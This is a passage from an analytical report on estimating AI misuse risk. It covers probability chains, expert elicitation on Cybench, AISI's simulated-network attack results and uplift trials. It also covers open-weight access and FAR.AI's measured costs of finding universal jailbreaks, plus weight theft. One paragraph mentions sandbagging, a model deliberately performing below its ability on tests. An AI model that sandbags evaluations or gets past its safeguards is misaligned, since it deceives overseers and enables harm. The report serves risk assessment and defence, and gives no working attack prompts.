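- Even people who know the rule don't update far enough. Imagining that someone has passed four stages is less persuasive than watching it happen.
- People treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage, so the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.
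- People favour middling probabilities and avoid figures like 95%, which sound overconfident.
- Someone who wants a low answer is tempted to list more stages.

The preference for middling figures matters most when an attack has many steps. The ransomware scenario for smaller companies has 11. If the true conditional probability of each step is 0.9, the attack succeeds 31% of the time, but an expert who cautiously estimates 0.8 for each step gets 9%. A developer that wants to show its model is safe has a reason to divide the attack into many steps.

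In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky had singled out one of Kaufman's estimates, about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them), as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't already collapsed. He also tried to update on the earlier stages. He thought reviving him as a computer simulation was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world able to do it at all would probably have very cheap computing.

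Kaufman agrees that it is hard to take a string of imagined surprises into account, and counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also says the method works fairly well for businesses, which estimate what share of people will get through each step on the way to a purchase and multiply the shares. According to him, this does a lot better than guessing the overall rate.

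In the business case, a shop can count the customers who reach the payment page and see how many pay. That rate is already conditional, because only people who completed the earlier steps reach the page. Most misuse estimates lack such data, though some may exist for common cybercrime. For an attack that has rarely or never happened, experts have to imagine the people who would complete each step, which both Yudkowsky and Kaufman consider hard. They both accept the chain rule but disagree about whether people can supply good conditional probabilities.

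Abandoning the steps would also make it harder to see where attackers get stuck. Leaving near-certain steps out of the elicitation offers partial protection, because cautious experts then can't mark them down. Murray and colleagues didn't ask their experts about any step with a baseline of at least 85%, mainly to save effort. But the estimate then omits any help the model gives on those steps. Raising a step from 0.85 to 1 makes the attack 1.18 times as likely, and raising three such steps would make it 1.63 times as likely.

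Preferring middling figures can also inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* concerns events that can come about in several ways. If someone lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, those figures imply a 65% chance of disaster.

### Three ways to include the dependence

The most direct remedy is to include the common cause in the calculation. A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of uncertain events or quantities, with arrows from each one to those it directly influences. The event at the start of an arrow is called a parent of the event at the end, and each event has a probability for every combination of its parents' values. In the three-step example, access is the common parent of all three steps, so each step needs two probabilities, 0.60 and 0.25. The network then gives 0.0757 without anyone having to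 estimate 0.427 or 0.499 directly.

Assessors can add skill as another parent, with arrows to access and to every step. If skill has two levels, each step needs four probabilities, one for each combination of skill and access. An 11-step path would need 44 of these, plus two for access and one for the share of skilled actors. This is why assessors don't add a parent for every influence they can think of.

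Separate estimates for each type of actor serve the same purpose without a network. The assessor multiplies the probabilities along the whole path for skilled groups, does the same for less skilled ones, and only then averages the two results, weighted by the number of groups of each type. The multiplication must come before the averaging. Experts may also find a specific group easier to judge than a mixture. The operational capacity levels in the cyber report are a coarse version of this method. They separate amateurs from syndicates, but syndicates at the same level still differ from each other, as do their targets.

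**Copulas** are useful when the assessor believes that events are linked but can't say what links them. A copula is a function that combines the separate probability distributions of several quantities into a joint distribution without changing the separate ones. If two steps each have a probability of 0.355, the probability of completing both could be anything from 0 to 0.355. It is 0.126 if the steps are independent and 0.152 with shared access, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.11. Over three steps, that weak correlation raises the result from 0.0447 to 0.0757.

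A copula still requires an estimate of the correlation, though, which experts may find harder to judge than a probability. It also can't show what effect a safeguard would have. With an access node, an assessor can lower *a* and recalculate, but a correlation of 0.11 could reflect access, skill or weak targets, which call for different responses.

### What SaferAI's models include

SaferAI, the AI risk management organisation behind Murray and colleagues' papers, uses Bayesian networks in its cyber models. Each step in a network depends directly on the previous step and on the AI model's benchmark score. The experts therefore estimate the probability of success at each step given success at the one before, for an AI model of stated ability.

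The full chain rule conditions each step's probability on all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on only the previous step is equivalent, because failure at any step means that the whole attack fails. This holds if a group can reach a step only by completing everything before it, since "has completed step 2" then implies "has completed step 1". It doesn't hold if the expert pictures a group known only to have succeeded at step 2. In the three-step example, such an expert would know of only one success and would use 0.427 for the third step instead of the correct 0.499, which would make the product 0.065, about 14% too low.

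Murray and colleagues also allow the calculation to follow a different order from the attack. Success at the previous step on the list then no longer guarantees success at all the steps before it, so it is safer for the question to name every step the group has already completed.

The treatment of skill is less clear. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest a common parent for an influence such as the attacker's skill, and copulas where no cause can be identified. They then say that for simplicity they decided against "these more advanced methods" in the cyber work, but later in the paper they say that they handle shared causes by adding common parents. The common parent they describe in the cyber report is the benchmark score, which explains why several steps become easier together when the model improves. It can't explain why one syndicate does better than another with the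 same model, because the score is the same for both.

| Dependence | Treatment in the cyber models |
|---|---|
| Later steps on earlier ones | Included: experts assume that the previous step succeeded |
| Several steps on the model's ability | Included through the benchmark score |
| One expert's estimates on each other | Included: each simulation run uses a single expert's answers |
| Repeated uses of one tactic | Left to the expert, who gives one probability for all of them |
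| Alternative techniques or routes | Left out: the formulas assume independence |
| Later steps on a partial or noisy success | Left out: each step either succeeds or fails |
| Number of attackers on the probability of success | Left out |
| Access | Left out: every attacker has complete access |

Using one expert's answers at a time, rather than averaging the experts at each step, can change the result substantially. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.2. Their products are 0.216 and 0.008, which average to 0.112. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.4³ = 0.064. Using one expert's answers at a time accounts for links between that person's opinions, but the expert's conditional estimates must already account for links between one attacker's successes at different steps.

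If an assessor ignores a common cause, the estimate is too low when the attacker needs every step to succeed and too high when any one route is enough. Suppose an attacker can try two routes, each with the same average probability of success as before, 0.355, and access to the model helps with both. The probability that at least one works is 0.558, but the formula for independent routes gives 0.584. A group without access tends to fail at both, so the second route adds less than the formula assumes.

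Murray and colleagues say that one could expect more attackers to try when the probability of success is higher. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave 100 groups with a success rate of 0.10 or to draw in 300 groups with a success rate of 0.30, and each group makes one attempt. The expected number of successes is the average of 10 and 90, which is 50. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate instead gives 200 · 0.20 = 40.

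The methodology paper also identifies a common cause outside the attack. All the models rely on benchmark results being accurate. But testers may have failed to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the AI model may have deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging). Either would make the estimates too low at many steps at once, and in every scenario that relies on the same tests. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added the probability of such a failure to the network, it would outweigh any other parameter.

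## Estimating the chance of success given access

Assessors have to estimate the chance of success for a specific actor, target and deadline, but there are few records of how often attackers succeed with a model's help, so they rely on indirect evidence. They can ask experts what a model's test results would mean for a real attacker, as SaferAI's malware pilot did in March 2025, or they can give people the model under controlled conditions and count how often they succeed.

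### From hacking exercises to probabilities

Cybench, the benchmark in the pilot, consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. These are hacking puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in software to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each exercise lists the time the fastest human team took to solve it, from a few minutes to about a day. Models rarely solve exercises that took humans a long time while failing those that took a short time, so the longest human time at which a model reliably succeeds is a fair summary of its ability on the benchmark.

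Murray and colleagues chose five exercises that had taken people between 7 and 330 minutes. Only four exercises in the benchmark had taken longer than that. The researchers wanted tasks that were closer to an attacker's work than a defender's and had some relevance to malware. For each exercise, the experts assumed that it was the hardest the model could reliably solve, and that the criminal group had access to the model and had succeeded at spear phishing. They then estimated the group's chance of success at the malware step. The baseline of 25% came from professional forecasters in another study, so the experts had to estimate only p1.

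The workshop used IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation in which people answer, see each other's answers and then answer again. In IDEA, participants discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. In each 15-minute exercise of the pilot, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and entering a first estimate with a short reason, five minutes discussing each other's answers, and two and a half minutes revising their own.

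Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour, so seven answered throughout. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question, so the published answers come from seven people for the first two exercises and only five for the other three.

The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart. Averaging their final answers gives:

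| Hardest exercise the model solves | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues then fitted a curve through the answers, giving less weight to exercises on which the experts disagreed. The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve most exercises of up to about 32 minutes. The reported chance of success was 30–35% with such a model and 40–65% with one that had mastered the whole benchmark.

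The five final answers for the hardest exercise were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None of them lies inside the second range, which wrongly suggests that the panel roughly agreed on a figure near 50%.

### Why the groups disagreed

The groups agreed on the easiest exercise, where everyone's final estimate was between 25.5% and 30%. Their estimates diverged on the second exercise before they had discussed it. Group A's first answers ranged from 35% to 55%, and Group B's from 25.1% to 30%. By then, each group had discussed only one exercise, for five minutes. The gap may have come from that discussion or from who happened to be in each group, and the data don't show which.

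The discussions probably widened the gap between the two groups' estimates. On the 244-minute exercise, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after talking with two others who had said 55% and 60%. In Group B, an expert wrote that the discussion had led them to give more weight to whether the hardest exercise resembled a real network and less to its difficulty, and they settled on 38%.

That expert had already said they couldn't have solved the previous exercise within four hours, so Group B didn't think the exercises were easy. Its members gave low figures because they doubted that the skill would transfer. They argued that an exercise isolates one technical problem, whereas developing real malware means handling many connected problems at once. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a model that solves hard technical problems supplies what they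 lack. One member pointed out that the hardest exercise involved getting past a type of website filter that even competent attackers struggle with.

Group A's average estimate fell slightly between the 42-minute and the 123-minute exercise, so its estimates didn't simply rise with solve time. One member, who called the longer exercise tedious and thought it needed less creativity, went down from 45% to 40%. Another wondered whether solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. A long solve time can also mean that an exercise depends on some obscure piece of knowledge, and having that knowledge is weak evidence of general ability.

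### How much weight five answers can bear

A conventional 95% confidence interval around the five answers for the hardest exercise runs from 35% to 81%. This is too narrow because the calculation assumes the experts answered independently, but they had spent the workshop reading and discussing each other's answers. The sample is closer to two independent opinions than to five. Adding experts in several separate groups would have revealed more than adding the same number to the existing groups.

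Some participants also said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Presenting the exercises in random order would have reduced this effect. The short deadlines are another weakness. SaferAI's later study gave its nine experts a much larger task.

The pilot shows that every expert expected some uplift from a model that could solve the hardest exercise, and it shows where they disagreed. It doesn't support entering 58% in the equation as if the panel had agreed on it. With the access probability of 0.30 from the earlier example, Group A's average gives an uplift of 0.30 · (0.72 − 0.25) = 0.141 at the malware step, and Group B's gives 0.30 · (0.38 − 0.25) = 0.039. An assessor should carry both figures through the calculation and, if they lead to different decisions about safeguards, investigate the disagreement first.

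Murray and colleagues concluded that more capture-the-flag benchmarks wouldn't settle such disputes. They called for tests closer to the real steps of an attack, including uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't.

### Cybench since the pilot

The figure of 30–35% is out of date. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks scores on several benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 4 at 38% on Cybench in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% that September. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, both that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved every exercise on every attempt. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises, for technical reasons, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the model that the experts were asked to imagine in March 2025 existed about a year later.

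The pilot's mapping puts the estimate for such a model between Group B's 38% and Group A's 72%. The mapping can't be used to estimate the chance for stronger models, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 100%. When Anthropic compared its newest models in September 2026, the tests it named included ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

A newer test, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, measures whether a model can carry out a complete attack scenario. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. Doroshenko, in a newsletter of June 2026, gives the leading score as 36.7%, by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's models had by then solved all the Cybench exercises they were set, so the lower score on complete scenarios gives Group B some support.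 But Group B had expected only minimal help from AI, and a score of 36.7% is hardly a minimal capability.

### Four kinds of evidence and what each estimates

Direct tests reduce the guesswork in using an exercise to estimate a real crime's chance of success. But different tests estimate different conditional probabilities, so an assessor can't use their results interchangeably in the equation.

| Evidence | Probability it estimates | Place in the equation |
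|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model solves an exercise, given that a tester has set it up | None directly: experts have to convert it into p1 |
| Simulated range | The model completes an attack alone, given a foothold in an undefended network | p1 for the later steps of the path, without defenders |
| Human trial | A participant completes a task, given the model, and the same without it | p1 and p0, for people like the participants |
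| Incident report | The attacker used a model, given that an attack happened and someone discovered it | None directly: it reverses the condition |

A benchmark is the furthest from a real attack. No criminal has to think of the right request, and no victim can respond. The tester has also already established that a solution exists, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system that has no usable weakness.

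### A simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones. It represents a company's network, and an attack on it has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, so the range can separate two models that both have perfect scores on Cybench. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last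 Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

In this test, "access" means both AISI's access to the model and the model's access to the simulated network. AISI used a model that was closed to the public and instructed it to attack. The newer version also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI doesn't state in either report whether any misuse filters were active, but refusals evidently didn't prevent the successful runs. Because AISI gave the model network access, the test starts after the attacker has got in and doesn't measure phishing or any other way of entering.

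The 0.6 figure is an estimate of p1 for all the steps from that foothold to takeover. It already includes navigating the network and gaining control of more machines, so an assessor who multiplied it by separate probabilities for those steps would count them twice.

The estimate is also imprecise. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%, and 6 in 10 with a rate between about 31% and 83%, so some of the doubling between April and May could be luck. More runs would narrow these margins, but only for this network. The same version of Mythos Preview succeeded half as often on Cooling Tower, and real companies differ far more than these two test ranges do.

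The chance of success also depends on how much the attacker can spend. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and found that performance was still improving at the limit. The measured success rate therefore applies to that budget, and a scenario with a richer attacker would need a higher estimate.

Defence is the largest difference from a real attack. The ranges have no staff watching for intruders and lack security tools that companies often have. There is also no penalty for a model that sets off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once inside, but AISI couldn't say the same of well-defended ones. If defenders would have stopped two-thirds of the successful runs, the estimated chance of success given access would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, but the tests don't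 show what that fraction would be.

The tests can also underestimate the chance of success, because the model worked alone, whereas a skilled criminal could step in when it got stuck. The April version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it couldn't get through the ordinary office-computing part, so it never reached the industrial equipment that the range was built to test. Someone who knew how to get past that obstacle might have helped it succeed.

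### Novices in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial measures how well people do with AI and how well they do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

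The 77 people with access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content) switched off. This is close to the unrestricted use that the pilot's experts had to imagine. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Because access was assigned at random, the people who had it were no more skilled, on average, than those who didn't, which is rarely true of criminals who obtain access themselves.

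The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These rates put p1 below p0, so the estimated uplift is negative. But nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

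The results for separate tasks are a little more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was significant. If this help was real and the models did nothing for the other two tasks, completing the whole sequence would be 1.25 times as likely, which would raise 6.6% to about 8%. A trial of this size could hardly detect such a change.

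Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI models most plausibly give a modest benefit, but an assessor who needs a figure for p1 should use the whole range.

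The trial also tests how well experts predict such results. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The trial's planners had expected even more people to succeed without models. They assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three tasks, which multiply to 13%. They raised this to 18.8% because people who do well at growing cells are also more likely to do well at producing the virus. They were right to account for this dependence between steps, but their estimate was still nearly three times the observed 6.6%. The success rate for cell culture was close to what they had assumed, so the other two tasks must have been much harder than expected. Estimates like those in the malware pilot, which nobody can check against an outcome, deserve at least as much caution.

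The trial differed from a real attack in several ways. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. The observed rates are therefore conditional on having a laboratory and supplies, and the attack path should include obtaining them as a separate step with its own probability. The trial couldn't have detected any help that models give with that step. Participants also had no human advice and couldn't study between sessions, restrictions that a determined attacker wouldn't face.

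Access didn't guarantee good use, either. Some participants barely used the models, and about 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, although judging cell health is partly visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

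### A cyber trial that dated within months

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment in cybersecurity, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI models while they attempted three chains of hacking challenges. Most differences in completion between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, models raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without a model.

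Access differed from that in the biology trial. Half of the people with models encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. The measured success rate therefore already reflects refusals, and it should be multiplied by the probability that an attacker has an ordinary account.

The result soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model program on a computer by itself. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled processes. Participants in the trial had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025.

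The retest has no control group, and the researchers operated the tool themselves, so it isn't a second measurement of human uplift. But it shows that the trial's low success rates on the harder chains now understate what a novice could do. Because the models in the retest were publicly available, the baseline for newer models has also risen.

The biology result may not have become outdated in the same way, because an agent can finish a hacking challenge on its own, while cell culture still requires a person to handle the cells. The cyber challenges, like AISI's ranges, also had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

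### Incident reports

Only incidents involve real attackers, victims and defences, so they avoid most of the problems above. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent case in which a swarm of AI agents kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries. This shows that such an operation is possible. But to estimate a success rate, an assessor would also need to know how many comparable attempts failed, and failed attempts seldom become public.

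A large collection of incidents would still answer a different question from the one in the equation. Investigators who discovered every successful attack would learn the probability of access given success, which was 51% after one step in the earlier example, rather than p1, which was 60%. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it needs the overall success rate and the access probability as well:

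p1 = P(access | success) · P(success) / a = 0.507 · 0.355 / 0.30 = 0.60

The two percentages are close here only by coincidence. If the probability of access were 0.05 and everything else stayed the same, a model would be involved in 11% of successful attacks, although p1 would still be 60%.

The way misuse is discovered can distort the figures further. A victim's investigators see the damage but may find no trace of the model that helped cause it. The model's developer may see the suspicious requests, including those behind failed attacks, without learning what happened to the target. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and the teams who track cyberattacks build a shared database linking misuse of models to malicious activity. If it recorded both failed and successful attempts, it could supply the missing total number of attempts, at least for attackers whom the developers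 detect.

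## Estimating the chance of access

Murray and colleagues' experts assumed that the attacker already had access, so an assessor has to estimate the chance of access, *a*, separately by considering the routes an attacker could take. An attacker might download an open-weight model, get around a closed model's safeguards, steal its weights, use a stolen or falsely obtained account, or abuse access that the developer has approved.

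Each estimate, like p1, needs a stated actor and time period. Access here means unrestricted use of a model capable enough for the step in question.

### Open-weight models

Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on the developer controlling the model, and publishing the weights permanently gives up that control. Users with the weights can also often undo refusal training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). For an actor who can run an open-weight model, *a* is close to 1.

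Price rarely prevents access. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated company network, The Last Ones, costs about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. To keep a hosting company from seeing the requests, an attacker has to buy or rent hardware and set up the model. That might stop an amateur but probably not a syndicate of ten professionals.

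It is harder to tell whether an open model is capable enough yet. Researchers usually estimate this from the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. The estimate used Epoch's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

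For cyberattacks, AISI found that open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February, but on the simulated networks it only matched a model from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. Its tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

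These figures date quickly and show no clear trend. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Estimates made within a few months of each other can also differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months for the average lag, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 gives four to eight months, based on external data. The choice of tests may have a larger effect than is apparent from either figure. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that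 poor hosting of open models may inflate the gap on private tests.

The lag between closed and open models can be turned into a probability of access. Suppose an assessment covers one year, starting on the day a closed model first becomes capable enough for some step. With a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open model will be available for five to eight months of that year. An attack at a random time that year has a 0.42 to 0.67 chance of coming after the open model's release. If the true lag is twice as long, the range drops to between 0 and 0.33. The calculation assumes that open models will keep pace with closed ones, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

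### Matching the success rate to the model

An attacker who downloads a model usually gets a weaker one than the best closed model, so p1 needs a new estimate for that model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed 6 and 7. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

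Suppose 5% of groups have a closed model that succeeds at this task with probability 0.6, and all the others run an open model that succeeds with probability 0.1. The overall probability is:

0.05 · 0.6 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 0.125

Using the closed model's success rate for every group would give 0.6, nearly five times the right figure. Ignoring the open model would give 0.03, about a quarter of the right figure. The closed model's uplift over the open one is 0.05 · (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.025. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 40%.

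The gap between open and closed models differs from step to step, so a single discount for open models being weaker won't work. CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The strongest closed models developed an attack that could run any code they chose in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 may therefore add almost nothing at a step that requires this skill.

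For other steps, an open model is already capable enough. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. If a step needs only the skills that frontier models had six months ago, a model six months behind the frontier is no less dangerous at that step.

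### Circumvented safeguards

The best public evidence on closed models comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. For the leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester composed the other 500.

The researchers ran every candidate on a few harmful requests and dropped those that did badly. They tried the survivors on more requests and finally on 72 in each of five domains. A jailbreak counted as universal for a domain if it drew detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of that domain's requests. Timm and colleagues then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one by testing candidates in random order, with a cheap first check before each full test:

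| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

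"Over $14,200" means that none of the candidates was universal for that model and domain.

The costs depend heavily on the method of calculation. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives $24, which is the researchers' total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found, although an attacker needs only one. The table's $206 is for an attacker who looks for one jailbreak and confirms that it works reliably. Without the cheap first check, that estimate rises to $954. The models rank the same under each method, but anyone who quotes a dollar figure should specify which attacker it describes.

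These figures cover the price of the queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the labour of building one. They are not probabilities of access. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, which matters if access means use of the model's real capabilities.

The few hundred dollars needed to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur hacker, so the price wouldn't stop anyone who had the tools. Even the $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 is under 2% of the million dollars that a syndicate might spend on an operation. If a syndicate fails to get past that model's safeguards, the price of queries won't be the reason.

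Skill made a large difference. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 6.3% were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500, the shares were 77% and 46%. An estimate of *a* for novices is therefore a poor guide to *a* for experts.

Evidence of this kind can become outdated with the next model release. Timm and colleagues found that the tester's ten universal jailbreaks for biology worked on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5, while in the other domains the newer model was at least as vulnerable as the old one. Developers can also change the filters around a model between releases.

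### What a failed attack proves

If a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, finds no way past a model's safeguards, its result supports an upper limit on how common working attacks are. Suppose a share *f* of the candidate attacks in a large pool would work. The chance that *n* random draws all fail is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/n. After *n* failures, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that *f* is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues used it to calculate the $14,200.

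For the 1,000 random candidates, the limit is 0.3%. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so the test can't rule out 300,000 working jailbreaks. If *f* were at the limit, an attacker who tried 100 random candidates would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked, and one who tried 1,000 would have a 95% chance. The failed test is therefore compatible with an access probability of zero, but also with near-certain access for a persistent attacker. For the same reason, the $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a jailbreak, and a lucky attacker would pay less.

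The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the pool. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the team deliberately left out harder attacks, which adapt to the model's replies. The test was meant as a minimum standard. However many of the simpler attacks fail, the results put no statistical limit on the chance that an adaptive attack succeeds.

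Mistakes in scoring can hide successes as well. An automated evaluator judged the answers, and human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it misses that many at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence. This doubt applies less to the results for Claude and GPT, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among 100 answers from an earlier Claude model and 100 from an earlier GPT model.

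### Stolen weights

An attacker who stole a closed model's weights could use the model without the developer's filters or bans. RAND devised its five levels of operational capacity for this threat, so an assessor can separately estimate how likely a cybercrime syndicate (OC3) or a leading intelligence agency (OC4) would be to succeed against a given developer. The evidence is mainly security audits, simulated break-ins and reports of real ones, and developers have good reason to keep most of it confidential.

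A few years without a known theft don't show that the risk is low. Suppose five developers have each gone three years without one. By the rule of three, 15 developer-years without an event are compatible with a yearly rate of up to 20% per developer, and the limit would be higher if some thefts went unnoticed. One careless change can also weaken security, so last year's audit may be out of date.

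Insiders are a threat as well as skilled hackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave human intelligence threats high ratings for the theft of research methods, which people can memorize more easily than weights. Even so, an assessor who assumes that only states can steal weights should explain what would stop a bribed employee.

### Stolen and false accounts

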